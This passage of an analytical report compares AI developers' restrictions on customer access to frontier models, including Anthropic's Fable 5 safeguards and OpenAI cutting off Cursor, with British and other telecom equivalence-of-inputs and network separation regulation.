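Anthropic did not list rivalry as a reason for the measures, although one heading in the system card calls them "competitive use safeguards". Outsiders disagreed about how much a competitive motive would matter. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic may have mixed motives and considers the competitive one legitimate too. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) accepts the limits on hacking and bioweapons but says Anthropic used safety arguments "to hinder potential competitors", after benefiting from research that others had published freely.

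The design of the classifiers gives some evidence of both a safety motive and a competitive one. They judge requests by topic, so they should also catch those from a university group that builds training software and sells nothing, which a rule meant only to exclude competitors would not need to cover. But Anthropic's stated concern was developers with weaker safeguards than its own, and a rule aimed at them would let through a rival that could prove its safeguards were just as good. Anthropic has verification schemes for security and biology, but apparently none for model development. If it opened one and admitted a serious competitor, the safety explanation would be much more convincing.

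The hidden version is the most troubling part of the episode for outside customers, even though it lasted only days. Customers can complain or go elsewhere when they get a refusal, but when they get a slightly worse answer they will probably blame the question, the prompt or their own product.

### Cursor, August 2026

In June 2026 SpaceX, which already owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, announced that it would buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but would get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

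OpenAI's main reason was distrust of Cursor's new owner. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) cites "our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". OpenAI says Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the admission was that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. This practice, called distillation, can transfer some of a model's abilities without access to the model itself. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, which helps explain the timing.

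OpenAI's safety reason was much vaguer. The company said that as AI becomes more capable it has "a new level of accountability" for making sure people use Astra within its terms, and that custom contracts with large partners help with safety at scale. It named no specific danger from supplying Cursor and did not mention a shortage of capacity.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and now a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. In early September, the shutoff was still scheduled for 12 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI went through with it.

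OpenAI's Codex competes with Cursor, and IDC expects Codex to gain because Cursor was a leading alternative for coding with OpenAI's models. Developers could still connect their own OpenAI keys to Cursor, but they would lose the built-in model selection, billing and routing. IDC's forecast does not establish why OpenAI acted.

The worry about distillation was plausible because Cursor handles many model answers to real programming tasks, and its new owner trains models that could learn from them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that Cursor was already shipping Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July. IDC also says that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, so the case depends on how much an owner's past conduct should count against a company it buys.

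OpenAI's treatment of other coding tools would help show its motive. If it sells Astra on normal terms to tools that compete just as hard with Codex but have no rival model developer as an owner, that supports the explanation based on ownership and past breaches. If those tools also lose access or get new models late, protecting Codex becomes the more likely motive. It would also help to know whether OpenAI first offered SpaceX a stricter contract, for example with audits and a ban on storing outputs, because a supplier worried only about misuse would have had reason to try that.

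### Why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf

Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off Windsurf because a rival laboratory was expected to own it. By August 2026, a rival laboratory's parent company owned Cursor, and Anthropic had banned that laboratory's developers only seven months earlier.

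In the meantime, Anthropic had agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). IDC infers that the value of this capacity may have outweighed Anthropic's concerns about competition from Cursor and Grok. It is plausible that the deal influenced the decision about Cursor, but this is a guess. Anthropic may also have seen Grok as a weaker threat than OpenAI's models, or had more capacity to sell.

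The shortage was real by then. Gergely quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. Before the SpaceX deal, Claude Code subscribers had reduced limits at peak hours. Anthropic removed those reductions when it announced the new capacity, and also raised API limits for its Opus models. Capacity is a believable explanation when a shortage affects a developer's own product as well as its customers. In the Windsurf case, however, the known cut affected a single customer.

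OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite decisions about the same customer, under the same owner, in the same week. OpenAI had a history of disputes with Musk, and Anthropic was renting a data centre from one of Musk's companies. Neither decision is much evidence of how dangerous it is to let Cursor sell access to a frontier model.

### The fear that developers will keep the best models

Beyond these four cases, application developers and their investors worry that model developers will stop selling their best models altogether. In April 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that it was only a matter of time before model creators alone had the most powerful models and everyone else got smaller versions distilled from them. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports the prediction and notes that Casado sits on Cursor's board, which gives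 him a stake in the argument.

The Fable 5 restrictions made the fear more concrete. Developers told The Information, a technology publication, that they worried Anthropic might later restrict even basic features for AI applications, and suspected it wanted to save its best technology for its own products. Some of the distrust comes from disputes unrelated to safety. Anthropic had invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then shortly before release added features that made it compete directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic had been "not consistently candid". Quinn Slack, a longtime Anthropic customer who runs the coding company Amp, warned that a single winner in the model race could "stomp their customers".

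Safety could give a developer a sincere reason to do what these customers fear. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting from August 2026, describes several pressures that together push developers that way. Governments want staged releases, and dangerous capabilities make outside access riskier. Anthropic has warned that a distilled copy of a model could inherit its dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and a former Anthropic researcher said that preventing distillation completely was basically impossible. If so, a developer that took the risk seriously enough might stop selling its strongest models while still using them in its own applications.

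The same article points out that developers do not have to weaken a model when it runs their own applications. But they sometimes do. Claude Code users, for example, also encounter Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

The developers have addressed the fear only indirectly. Anthropic says its limits on model development do not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work, and that its ban on building competing models is standard across the industry. When OpenAI announced the Cursor decision, it said it cared deeply about making its models broadly available to developers. Neither statement is a promise to sell customers every model the company uses in its own products.

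There is no public evidence that either company has kept a general-purpose model off the market to help its own applications. The closest documented example is Claude Security's head start with Mythos 5. Anthropic gave a safety reason for the head start, and any motive to protect its scanner is an inference.

Both companies also have a lot to lose from shutting customers out. API sales bring each of them billions of dollars, and The Information's reporting suggests that a leading supplier that restricted rivals in this way would face large antitrust investigations. Some customers are still preparing to lose access. Cursor and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, have started training their own models.

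## What did equivalence of inputs require of telephone companies?

In 2004 the British telephone company BT was in much the same position as an AI developer that sells both a model and a coding agent. It owned the lines to most British homes, rented them to competitors, and used them to sell its own telephone and broadband service. Competitors could choose how much of the network to rent. Wholesale line rental let a competitor resell an ordinary telephone line, and IPStream let it resell a finished broadband connection. Local loop unbundling let it rent only the copper wire and connect the wire to its own equipment in the exchange, the local building where the wires end.

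According to *United Kingdom*, a Cambridge University Press case study of British broadband, BT had only about a quarter of retail broadband customers but around 70 percent of the wholesale market. Firms that resold its connections could compete on little except price, because BT set the speeds and repair times for everyone. Unbundling would have let them offer something different, and Oftel, then the regulator, had ordered BT to provide it in November 1999. But by June 2005 there were only 63,000 unbundled lines, compared with 5.5 million broadband lines that BT's wholesale divisions supplied, according to the annexes to the *Notice under Section 155(1) of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2005) from Ofcom, Oftel's successor.

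### Why a ban on discrimination fell short

BT already had a duty not to discriminate "unduly" against competitors. It could still treat them differently if the difference did no material harm to competition or had an objective justification, meaning a reason unrelated to rivalry, such as a difference in cost. BT had reasonable arguments for many differences because its network and ordering systems dated from a time when no other company used them. Energis, a competing network company, objected that the rule only worked if the regulator could tell due from undue discrimination.

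Ofcom describes competitors' orders failing because the customer's address did not exactly match BT's database, which BT's retail arm could consult but competitors could not. BT also made competitors forecast their demand and penalised them for errors, but it did not ask its retail arm for forecasts. For a time, BT's systems rejected every line-rental order for a National Health Service line. Each problem could look minor and have an innocent cause, but together they made the wholesale products much worse.

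Even a simple factual question could take almost two years to settle. In April 2003 competitors asked whether BT's retail arm got faster repairs than they did. BT said in September that it did not, said in November that it did, and later returned to its first answer. The matter was not settled until January 2005.

Another dispute involved a safeguard for customers, some of whom had their calls switched to a competitor without their consent. BT could cancel a switch during a ten-day waiting period. Competitors alleged that BT also cancelled orders from people who had chosen to leave, and a related dispute was still open in mid-2005. AI developers' customers have a similar worry that safety limits could be misused.

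Ofcom suspected BT of favouring itself, but nobody ever won a discrimination case against it. There is strong evidence that competitors got worse service but much weaker evidence that BT intended this, and some of the differences may have been lawful under a rule that allowed justified ones. Competitors had reason to hold back investment whether or not the differences were intended or lawful.

### The undertakings of September 2005

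Ofcom could have referred BT to the Competition Commission, which had the power to break it up. Mondaq's *Ofcom announces key consultations on critical communications issues* calls this threat a "sword of Damocles" because an investigation would have been expensive and could have lasted years. BT instead offered legally binding undertakings, which Ofcom accepted on 22 September 2005. *BT Agrees New Regulatory Approach* (MarkJ, 2005) reports more than 230 separate undertakings. Ofcom thought a break-up would be disproportionate because consumers also gained from having one company run the network and sell services over it.

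The central undertaking was equivalence of inputs, set out in full in Ofcom's *Final statements on the Strategic Review of Telecommunications* (2005). It applied to a list of products and covered price, systems, timescales, service levels and commercial information about the products. "The same" meant "exactly the same", apart from trivial differences and some listed exceptions. BT also had to use the systems itself, in the same way as its competitors and with the same reliability. This was the main change from the older duty, under which BT could build one system for competitors and keep a better one for its retail arm. If BT and its competitors share a system that loses orders, BT loses sales too.

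Ofcom concluded that BT would therefore have "no incentive" to delay products or supply inferior ones. That was probably too optimistic, because BT could still gain by neglecting a product that competitors needed more than it did. For example, the full copper wire was less important to BT's own broadband business than a shared wire. Ofcom responded that BT planned to run both products on the same systems.

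Even with shared systems, BT could charge its retail arm and its competitors the same excessive price and still gain an advantage, because the retail arm's payment stays within BT while a competitor's payment is a real cost to the competitor. Ofcom therefore regulated the price of unbundled lines separately, based on the cost of providing them.

### Products and deadlines

BT could not switch to shared systems overnight, so most products had two deadlines. By the first, BT had to offer the shared version to competitors and use it for its own new customers. By the second, it had to have moved its existing retail customers over as well. The main deadlines were:

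| Product | What BT supplied | Shared version ready | BT's existing customers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPStream | A finished broadband connection | 31 December 2005 | 31 December 2006 |
| Shared unbundled line | The part of a copper wire's capacity that carries broadband | 30 June 2006 | 31 December 2006 |
| Full unbundled line | The whole copper wire | 30 June 2006 | 31 December 2006 |
| Wholesale extension service | An Ethernet link for business networks | 30 September 2006 | 31 March 2007 |
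| Wholesale line rental (analogue) | An ordinary telephone line | 30 June 2007 | 30 June 2010 |

Without the second deadline, BT could have left millions of existing customers on the old system and cared little about the new one. BT had to move 30 percent of ordinary telephone lines to the new system by mid-2008 and 70 percent by mid-2009.

The payments for delay were small for a company of BT's size. If BT missed the June 2006 date for unbundled lines, it owed 25 pence per line per month, or £15,750 a month on the 63,000 lines in use a year earlier. When competitors asked for wider compensation, Ofcom replied that a binding date mattered more.

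### Two broadband orders

Suppose that in 2007 two neighbours order broadband, one from BT Retail and the other from a competitor with its own equipment in the exchange. BT Retail orders an IPStream connection from BT Wholesale, another BT division, on the same terms as any other retailer. To provide it, BT Wholesale needs to use the customer's copper wire, so it orders a shared unbundled line from Access Services, the new division that ran BT's local network and soon took the name Openreach. The competitor orders the same kind of line directly from Access Services.

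From here on, both orders go through one ordering system, which checks the customer's address in the same way and rejects orders for the same reasons. Access Services charges the same price for both and commits to the same delivery time. Its engineers then connect one wire to BT's broadband equipment and the other to the competitor's. The same repair terms apply if either line develops a fault, and the same transfer process applies if either neighbour later changes supplier.

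The competitor still started at a disadvantage to BT. Before taking its first order, it had to rent space and power in the exchange and install equipment, while BT's was already there. BT could also use different credit checks and payment procedures for outside companies. A smaller retailer could avoid the investment by ordering IPStream, exactly as BT Retail did. It would then be on fully equal terms with BT Retail, but would be selling much the same connection.

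### Limits on information and staff incentives

Shared systems would not have helped much if BT Retail could influence the network's plans or see competitors' orders. The undertakings therefore barred Access Services staff from passing customers' confidential information to the rest of BT, unless the customer agreed or another division needed it to deliver the service. Staff elsewhere in BT could not see Access Services' commercially confidential plans for prices and new products unless competitors would normally get the same information. They could try to influence those plans only through channels open to competitors, so BT Retail had to submit a request for a new feature as other companies did.

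The rules made many exceptions for people whose work covered the whole group, including directors, lawyers, strategists and security staff. BT had to train them on what they could share. The division's headquarters team had to move into access-controlled offices within six months, and away from BT's competing businesses within eighteen months.

Access Services staff could earn bonuses only for their own division's performance and for complying with the undertakings, and BT could not pay those bonuses in its shares. Some competitors wanted the rule to cover pay rises too, but Ofcom disagreed because it considered bonuses and long-term incentives the most important part of performance pay. Staff could still join BT's general employee share plans, so they kept some interest in the whole group's profits.

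BT was also planning a new national network. Before launching a retail product on it, BT had to give competitors wholesale access early enough for them to launch at the same time. Competitors asked for a fixed notice period, but Ofcom refused because the right period might be a few weeks for one product and many months for another. Without a fixed period, the duty was flexible but harder to enforce, since BT and a competitor could reasonably disagree about how long the competitor needed.

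### When a comparable result was enough

Equivalence of outputs is a weaker duty that allows a supplier to serve competitors through a different system, as long as the result is comparable. Ofcom called it "equivalence of outcomes" and accepted it for some older products, including the partial private circuit, a dedicated line from a customer's premises to a competitor's network. For this and two other products, BT had to give competitors enough information to identify how their version differed from the one BT used, and then make reasonable efforts to resolve their complaints.

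Ofcom's reason was that it expected newer Ethernet products to replace partial private circuits, so rebuilding the old systems would have been wasteful. *United Kingdom* also notes that meeting the stricter duty cost more for existing products, which BT had to re-engineer, than for new ones, which it could design to comply from the start.

Most of the cost of equivalence of inputs comes early, when the supplier builds shared systems and moves its own customers onto them. Applying the duty too widely can also raise prices. Some competitors wanted BT to use the full unbundled line as the basis for wholesale line rental. Ofcom rejected this because it would have added unbundling costs to ordinary telephone lines and raised consumers' line rental.

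Equivalence of outputs is cheaper to introduce, but someone has to keep comparing the two systems. Oftel had tried this approach with wholesale line rental. In September 2003 it said that BT should publish performance figures, but the first ones came a year later, and some used the wrong definitions and could not be compared. A regulator that is less certain competitors are being treated fairly also has less reason to relax its rules on retail services, and Ofcom said it might deregulate less where it had only this kind of equivalence.

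The weaker duty can still be the better choice for a while. Competitors were losing orders because of mismatched addresses, so Ofcom had BT offer a separate address-checking service from January 2006. The service was not fully equivalent to what BT's retail arm had, but upgrading the existing database to that standard would have taken a long time, and new shared systems were due to replace it.

### Exemptions for security and other reasons

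The definition of equivalence of inputs allowed differences for national and crime-related security, physical security, and "security required to protect the operational integrity of the network". BT could add further security requirements only if Ofcom agreed. BT's original draft of this exception was broader, and Ofcom had it narrowed after respondents complained. A separate clause let BT do anything "necessary in connection with national security".

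Respondents had reason to be wary of a broad exception, because BT's worries about the integrity of its network had already made it hard for competitors to get into its exchanges on fair terms. Those worries had some basis, though, since a careless competitor could damage equipment that other companies' customers relied on.

The undertakings set conditions of entry for most equipment that competitors wanted to put in BT's exchanges. BT could require competitors to follow its security and safety standards and to avoid interfering with other equipment. If there was enough room and power, BT had to offer space on reasonable commercial terms to competitors that met these requirements, even if it would have preferred not to share the building.

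BT did not need Ofcom's agreement before relying on the kinds of security named in the definition, which is the rule's weak point. A competitor that suspected BT of using security as an excuse would have had to complain afterwards, knowing less than BT about the supposed risk.

BT could also seek exemptions for whole products. As a rule, Access Services could not supply anything to the rest of BT without offering it to competitors on equal terms. The undertakings themselves exempted some items, such as products for the core network that linked major exchanges, where Ofcom thought competition was already sufficient. For existing products that were not on any list, BT and Ofcom had four months to agree whether to exempt them, withdraw them or apply equivalence of inputs. Any remaining exemption would lapse after twelve months unless BT and Ofcom agreed otherwise.

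BT's *Exemptions and agreements wording* shows how exemptions worked. BT submitted draft applications by 21 January 2006 and received a temporary exemption while Ofcom considered them. Ofcom published its agreement that June. One exemption covered rearranging and building network for customers that were not communications companies. The commitments in BT (2017) kept some of these exemptions in force after the original undertakings ended.

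This procedure was fairly strict because equal treatment was the default, BT had to ask for an exception, and competitors could read the result. But the undertakings had to be changed often. The consolidated text in Ofcom (2014) includes 24 sets of changes made in under nine years.

### The earlier American rules

The United States had faced the same problem a generation earlier. In its Computer II decision of 1980, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) distinguished basic service, which carries a message unchanged, from enhanced services such as voicemail, which store or process it. AT&T, then the dominant telephone company, could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary with its own staff, accounts and computers. The subsidiary had to buy lines on the same published terms as its competitors did. After the 1984 break-up of AT&T, the FCC applied similar rules to the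 regional Bell companies that took over the local networks.

In its 1986 Computer III decision, the FCC began allowing Bell companies to sell enhanced services themselves, instead of through separate subsidiaries, if they gave competitors "comparably efficient interconnection". The FCC had concluded that separate subsidiaries duplicated costs and delayed useful services that worked best inside the network. Each company had to publish a plan covering matters such as technical quality, installation and repair, and had to charge its own enhanced service the published rates for network functions.

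The "comparably efficient" standard let a Bell company keep its own equipment inside an exchange while competitors connected from outside, provided that it limited the extra cost to them. That makes the American standard closer to equivalence of outputs than to the equivalence of inputs that BT later accepted. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside the FCC's decision, finding that the agency had not justified no longer requiring separate subsidiaries.

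## What did separating the network from the retail business achieve?

The American rules had put enhanced services in a subsidiary, but other countries later separated the network itself, to varying degrees. Functional separation makes the network a distinct division with its own managers and rules. Legal separation makes it a distinct company under the same owner. Structural separation gives it a different owner, which removes the reason to favour a retail arm but is usually the hardest to carry out.

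In Britain, BT's competitors rented far more of its lines after functional separation, although lower wholesale prices and new retailers also contributed to the increase. But BT still decided what network to build. Separation gave little protection to companies building competing networks, because Openreach, BT's network business, could hurt them with a discount it offered to every retailer.

### How four countries did it

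Openreach became a division of BT in 2005 and a distinct company, still owned by BT, in 2018. The 2018 change was meant to give it more say over its strategy. About 32,000 employees had to move to the new company, and the government had to extend its guarantee of BT's pension scheme to cover them. Ofcom would have liked Openreach to own the ducts and telegraph poles, but accepted in *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017) that a transfer could be costly, partly because of pensions. BT therefore kept the assets and gave Openreach control of them by contract.

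New Zealand went from functional to structural separation in under four years. In 2008 Telecom New Zealand, the former state monopoly, made its network a separate division called Chorus. In 2011 it split Chorus off as an independent listed company because the government wanted companies without a retail business to build its subsidised fibre network. Chorus won most of that work, with up to NZ$929 million of public funding. It still depended on income from the old copper lines. When the regulator ordered a large cut in copper prices in 2013, Chorus warned that it would struggle to pay for the fibre network.

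Australia built a new national network instead of splitting Telstra, the former monopoly, in two. In 2009 the government set up NBN Co, which sells only to retailers. Telstra agreed in 2011 to move its fixed-line customers onto the new network and lease its ducts to NBN Co, in return for payments it valued at A$11 billion. Retailers got a supplier with no retail arm to favour, but the public took on the financial risk. The network had cost about A$51 billion by 2020, when the government declared it complete. During construction, a new government replaced much of the planned fibre with older technologies, including copper, so a neutral owner did not guarantee the best network.

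Italy's separation had more to do with debt than with fair treatment. In July 2024 Telecom Italia (TIM) sold its fixed network to a group led by the American investment firm KKR, with Italy's finance ministry as a minority partner, for up to €22 billion. TIM kept its retail business and signed a long-term contract to use the network, now called FiberCop. It is too early to know how the sale has affected competition.

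### What changed after 2005

The number of unbundled lines grew from 63,000 in mid-2005 to more than 5 million by the end of 2008. Shared ordering systems probably helped, but wholesale charges for these lines had also fallen sharply in 2004 and 2005. Sky entered the market by buying a company that already had equipment in BT's exchanges, and Carphone Warehouse began advertising "free" broadband with its telephone service in 2006. Demand for broadband was also growing quickly. The rise in unbundled lines is good evidence that the whole package worked, but it cannot show how much separation contributed.

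Economists have measured the effects of unbundling more successfully than the effects of separation. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, compared local areas across the United Kingdom as competitors entered them. Entry increased broadband take-up only in the early years, but kept improving service quality after that. Comparing areas over time helps to rule out national trends, although competitors chose which exchanges to enter and may have picked the most promising ones. Nearly all of these areas had the same separation rules, so the study can't isolate the effect of those rules.

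Comparing countries addresses the question more directly but has other problems. *Vertical Separation of Telecommunications Networks* (Crandall, Eisenach and Litan, 2010) examined five countries with some form of separation and found no evidence that it had increased broadband take-up or investment. Five countries is a very small sample, and most had only a few years' experience of separation by then. Governments may also have chosen separation because their markets were already performing badly, which would make the results of separation look worse.

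BT thought the 2005 arrangement had been a success. BT Group's *Strengthening Openreach's independence* (2016) reports that the company had invested £10.5 billion in Openreach over ten years, that 90 percent of premises could get superfast broadband, that average speeds had risen twentyfold, and that British broadband prices were among the lowest in the EU's five biggest economies. BT had an obvious interest in this account, but Ofcom also credited the arrangement with bringing large new competitors into the residential market. BT's figures include no comparison with what would have happened without the arrangement, and speeds rose in most rich countries over the same decade.

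Northern Ireland offers a rough comparison because BT ran the network there through a single unit, without the functional separation used in Great Britain. Northern Ireland still reached the highest full-fibre coverage of the UK's four nations. Public subsidies and new network builders contributed a lot to this, and BT later promised equal treatment there too. The comparison suggests that other policies can matter more for coverage than separation does, but it is not evidence that separation holds back fibre.

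### Why equal supply was not enough

In February 2016 Ofcom concluded that functional separation had not done enough to stop BT from discriminating. The rules had worked fairly well for existing products, but BT could still discriminate because BT Group, the parent company, decided what Openreach would build next. According to Ofcom, BT Group had decided to invest in ultrafast broadband and chosen a technology before consulting Openreach's other customers.

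That technology was mainly G.fast, which gets higher speeds out of existing copper wires. BT planned to reach 10 million premises with ultrafast broadband this way by 2020, and saw a prospect of bringing full fibre to two million. A competitor could buy the G.fast service on the same terms as BT's retail arm, but equivalence of inputs did not give a competitor that wanted full fibre an equal chance to influence the plan. A customer of an AI developer could be in the same position even with equal access to every released model, because the developer would still decide what to train next.

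Competitors said BT's investment decisions would favour its own retail business. Ofcom agreed that this was a serious risk but did not find that BT had chosen G.fast to harm anyone. BT may just have wanted a cheaper upgrade that it could finish sooner. A regulator would find it very hard to prove which motive mattered more, which is a good reason to change who makes the decision.

BT Group denied that Ofcom had shown any harm and said that discrimination disputes had not accelerated since 2005. It mainly argued that integration encouraged investment. Openreach could count on BT's retail arm as an "anchor tenant", a large customer that would start selling a new service immediately and bring in revenue sooner. BT could also include expected retail profits when deciding whether a network was worth building. It said this was one reason it had accepted a payback period of around 20 years for its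 earlier investment in fibre to street cabinets.

The anchor-tenant argument is reasonable, but a network can get much the same benefit from a long-term contract with a large customer, as FiberCop does with TIM. The argument about retail profits partly supports Ofcom's case. If BT counts its own retail arm's profits but not its competitors', it has a reason to prefer the network that best suits its retail arm.

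### What BT agreed to change

BT's first offer, in July 2016, would have kept Openreach as a division with a more independent board. Ofcom rejected it, and in November announced that it would seek the European Commission's approval to impose changes. BT made a better offer in March 2017:

| | July 2016 offer | March 2017 commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Division of BT | Company owned by BT, with a majority of independent directors |
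| Chief executive | BT Group's chief executive makes the appointment | Openreach's board makes the appointment, but BT Group has a veto |
| Strategy and annual plans | BT Group's top executives review them before Openreach's board | Both review them at the same time |
| Staff | Remain BT employees | 32,000 become Openreach employees |
| Network assets | BT owns them, with no new contract | BT owns them, but a contract gives Openreach control |
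| Competitors' confidential plans | BT Group's chief executive and finance chief can see them without consent | Openreach needs the competitor's consent to share them |

Openreach also had to consult all its customers on major investments. This addressed the G.fast problem, since customers could now object or suggest something else before Openreach settled on a technology. In a confidential phase of the consultation, a competitor could propose sharing the cost of a new network without BT's executives finding out.

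BT kept some influence over Openreach. It still sets Openreach's overall budget, and Openreach has to consider BT Group's strategy as well as the interests of its other customers. Ofcom accepted this because a voluntary agreement would take effect sooner than an imposed one and leave investors with less uncertainty. It also warned that repeated or serious breaches could lead it to reconsider, and that structural separation was one possible outcome. BT met the last conditions in October 2018, and Ofcom then released it from the 2005 undertakings.

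### Fibre coverage and independence since 2018

Full-fibre coverage has grown since legal separation, from 6 percent of the UK in 2018 to more than 60 percent by September 2024, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring Openreach's independence* (2024). A year later it reached about three-quarters of homes, as Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2025) reports. Openreach built much of this itself. In 2016, BT had only two million premises in mind. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom set precedent by banning price cut on Openreach's UK broadband lines*, puts Openreach's coverage at 23.5 million premises in September 2026 and BT's planned investment at about £15 billion.

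Openreach may have replaced copper sooner because it was more independent and consulted customers who wanted fibre. But Ofcom had also changed its strategy in 2016 to encourage competing networks. It made it easier for other companies to run fibre through Openreach's ducts and along its poles, and in 2021 it adopted pricing rules intended to encourage investment. Companies such as CityFibre then built their own fibre networks, which the national coverage figures include. Openreach had to build quickly or lose customers, regardless of how it was governed. Competition from these networks was probably at least as important as legal separation.

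The evidence on BT's compliance is clearer. In its early reports, Ofcom saw progress but warned against complacency. In September 2025 it found that the commitments "continue to be working well" (*Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach*, 2017, updated annually). BT and Openreach had each reported few breaches, and Ofcom had opened no new formal investigations. It does not appear to have published an annual finding since.

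BT and Openreach can follow the rules and still have close ties. BT Group's finance chief, Patricia Cobian, joined Openreach's board on 1 December 2026, according to BT Group's *Openreach announces Board and executive changes*. The 2017 commitments allow such appointments as long as most directors are independent. Under structural separation, the owner of a competing retailer would not have a seat on the network company's board.

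### How equal discounts can harm competing networks

Equivalence of inputs protects retailers that rent from Openreach. It does much less for alternative networks, or "altnets", which compete with Openreach. An altnet such as CityFibre has to persuade retailers such as Sky and Vodafone to use its fibre, and Openreach can make that harder while treating all retailers the same.

The main dispute began in 2021 with a discount scheme called Equinox. Retailers got cheaper fibre if they met "order mix targets", which required enough of their new Openreach orders to be for full fibre instead of older products (*Openreach's Equinox 2*, 2023). Ofcom also wanted to move customers off copper, but a target that counts only orders placed with Openreach can penalise a retailer for using a rival network.

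Suppose a retailer signs up 100 customers in an area where both Openreach and an altnet have fibre. Ninety of them want fibre and ten want an older product that only Openreach sells. If the retailer orders everything from Openreach, 90 percent of its Openreach orders are for fibre. If it sends 50 of the fibre orders to the altnet, Openreach receives 40 fibre orders and 10 older ones, so the share falls to 80 percent. If the discount requires 85 percent, the retailer would lose it on the remaining 40 fibre orders, even though 90 of its customers would still have fibre. The altnet would have to cut its price enough to offset that loss.

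Ofcom did not think the real targets would put retailers off using altnets, and allowed the scheme. CityFibre appealed, arguing that Ofcom had not properly investigated how far CityFibre's network overlapped with Openreach's, according to the summary of the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *CityFibre Limited v Office of Communications* (2022). The overlap mattered because a retailer can only choose between fibre networks where both exist. Total Telecom's *Sun shines on Openreach's Equinox prices as CityFibre appeal fails* reports that the tribunal unanimously dismissed the appeal but urged Ofcom to keep watching the scheme's effects.

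In December 2022, Openreach proposed further discounts, known as Equinox 2, which Ofcom (2023) also allowed. CityFibre (2023) complained that BT was using discounts "to bind its wholesale customers and damage emerging competition". Openreach tried to reassure altnets by saying it planned no more changes to fibre prices before 31 March 2026, as the law firm Wiggin (2023) noted. In 2025, it launched a promotion for customers upgrading to fibre. The altnets' trade body accused Openreach of breaking its word, but Ofcom largely rejected their concerns, according to ISPreview's *INCA Blasts Ofcom for Rejecting Competition Concerns Over Openreach FTTP Price Cut* (2025).

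An AI developer could do something similar by offering every application maker the same discount for sending most of its requests to that developer's models. Other model developers could still lose business they might have won on quality or price.

### The discount Ofcom blocked

In 2026 Ofcom finally blocked one of Openreach's offers. A retailer that brought Openreach more new fibre customers than usual would have received £35 back for each extra connection, plus up to £9.50 a month for up to 30 months, a maximum of £320 per customer.

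Ofcom judged the offer by its effect on an efficient altnet that rents space in Openreach's ducts and on its poles. Openreach has to leave a large enough gap between what it charges for that space and what it charges retailers for finished fibre lines for such an altnet to cover its other costs. Ofcom's *Openreach's proposed commercial offers* (2026) provisionally concluded that the discount might not leave a large enough gap. Openreach was offering low prices for the new customers altnets needed most, while charging the same as before for everyone else. Altnets were already charging low prices across their customer base and had less room to match the discount.

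Ofcom confirmed the decision in late September. It had allowed a separate £50 rebate in areas served by Virgin Media, a large cable network, because it thought this smaller discount was unlikely to harm competition in the long term. So Ofcom allows some targeted price cuts, even from a company with as much market power as Openreach.

Openreach replied that regulation should not "protect poor business models", as Jackson reports. The objection has some merit, because blocking a discount costs consumers money now in return for competition that may never develop. In Baldock (2026), *Ofcom blocks Openreach wholesale rebate deal*, Alex Tofts of the comparison site Broadband Genie warned of the risk to household bills. The article also describes altnets as already failing and merging. If most of them disappear anyway, consumers will have paid higher prices and gained very little.

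Openreach's largest network competitor is also scaling back its plans. In early November, Virgin Media O2 said it would stop upgrading its network to fibre, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly*. A week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the company was close to a deal to use Openreach's fibre instead. Virgin Media O2's chief executive was also calling for a full investigation of BT's acquisition of TalkTalk, a retailer that buys fibre from Openreach. If both deals go ahead, BT will own one more of Openreach's customers, and Virgin Media O2, one of BT's biggest retail competitors, will start to depend on Openreach's network.

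## How have regulators checked that treatment was equal?

A retailer that rents lines from Openreach knows how long its own customers wait for an installation, but not how long BT's customers wait. Openreach has both figures, so a regulator has to make it disclose them and then check that they are accurate. Regulators in Britain and the United States developed several ways of doing this. These methods worked fairly well for installations, repairs and other work that a network company does thousands of times a month, but much less well for decisions about what to build and how a product should work.

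### Performance figures

The most direct check is to measure how the supplier treats its own business and its competitors, using the same measures for both, and compare the results. Ofcom requires this for Openreach's ducts and poles, which competing networks use to run their own fibre. According to Ofcom's *Openreach Monitoring Report* (2024), Openreach has to share the comparison with the industry as well as with Ofcom. Since June 2023 the comparison has included more detail on how long Openreach takes to make room in full ducts and on full poles.

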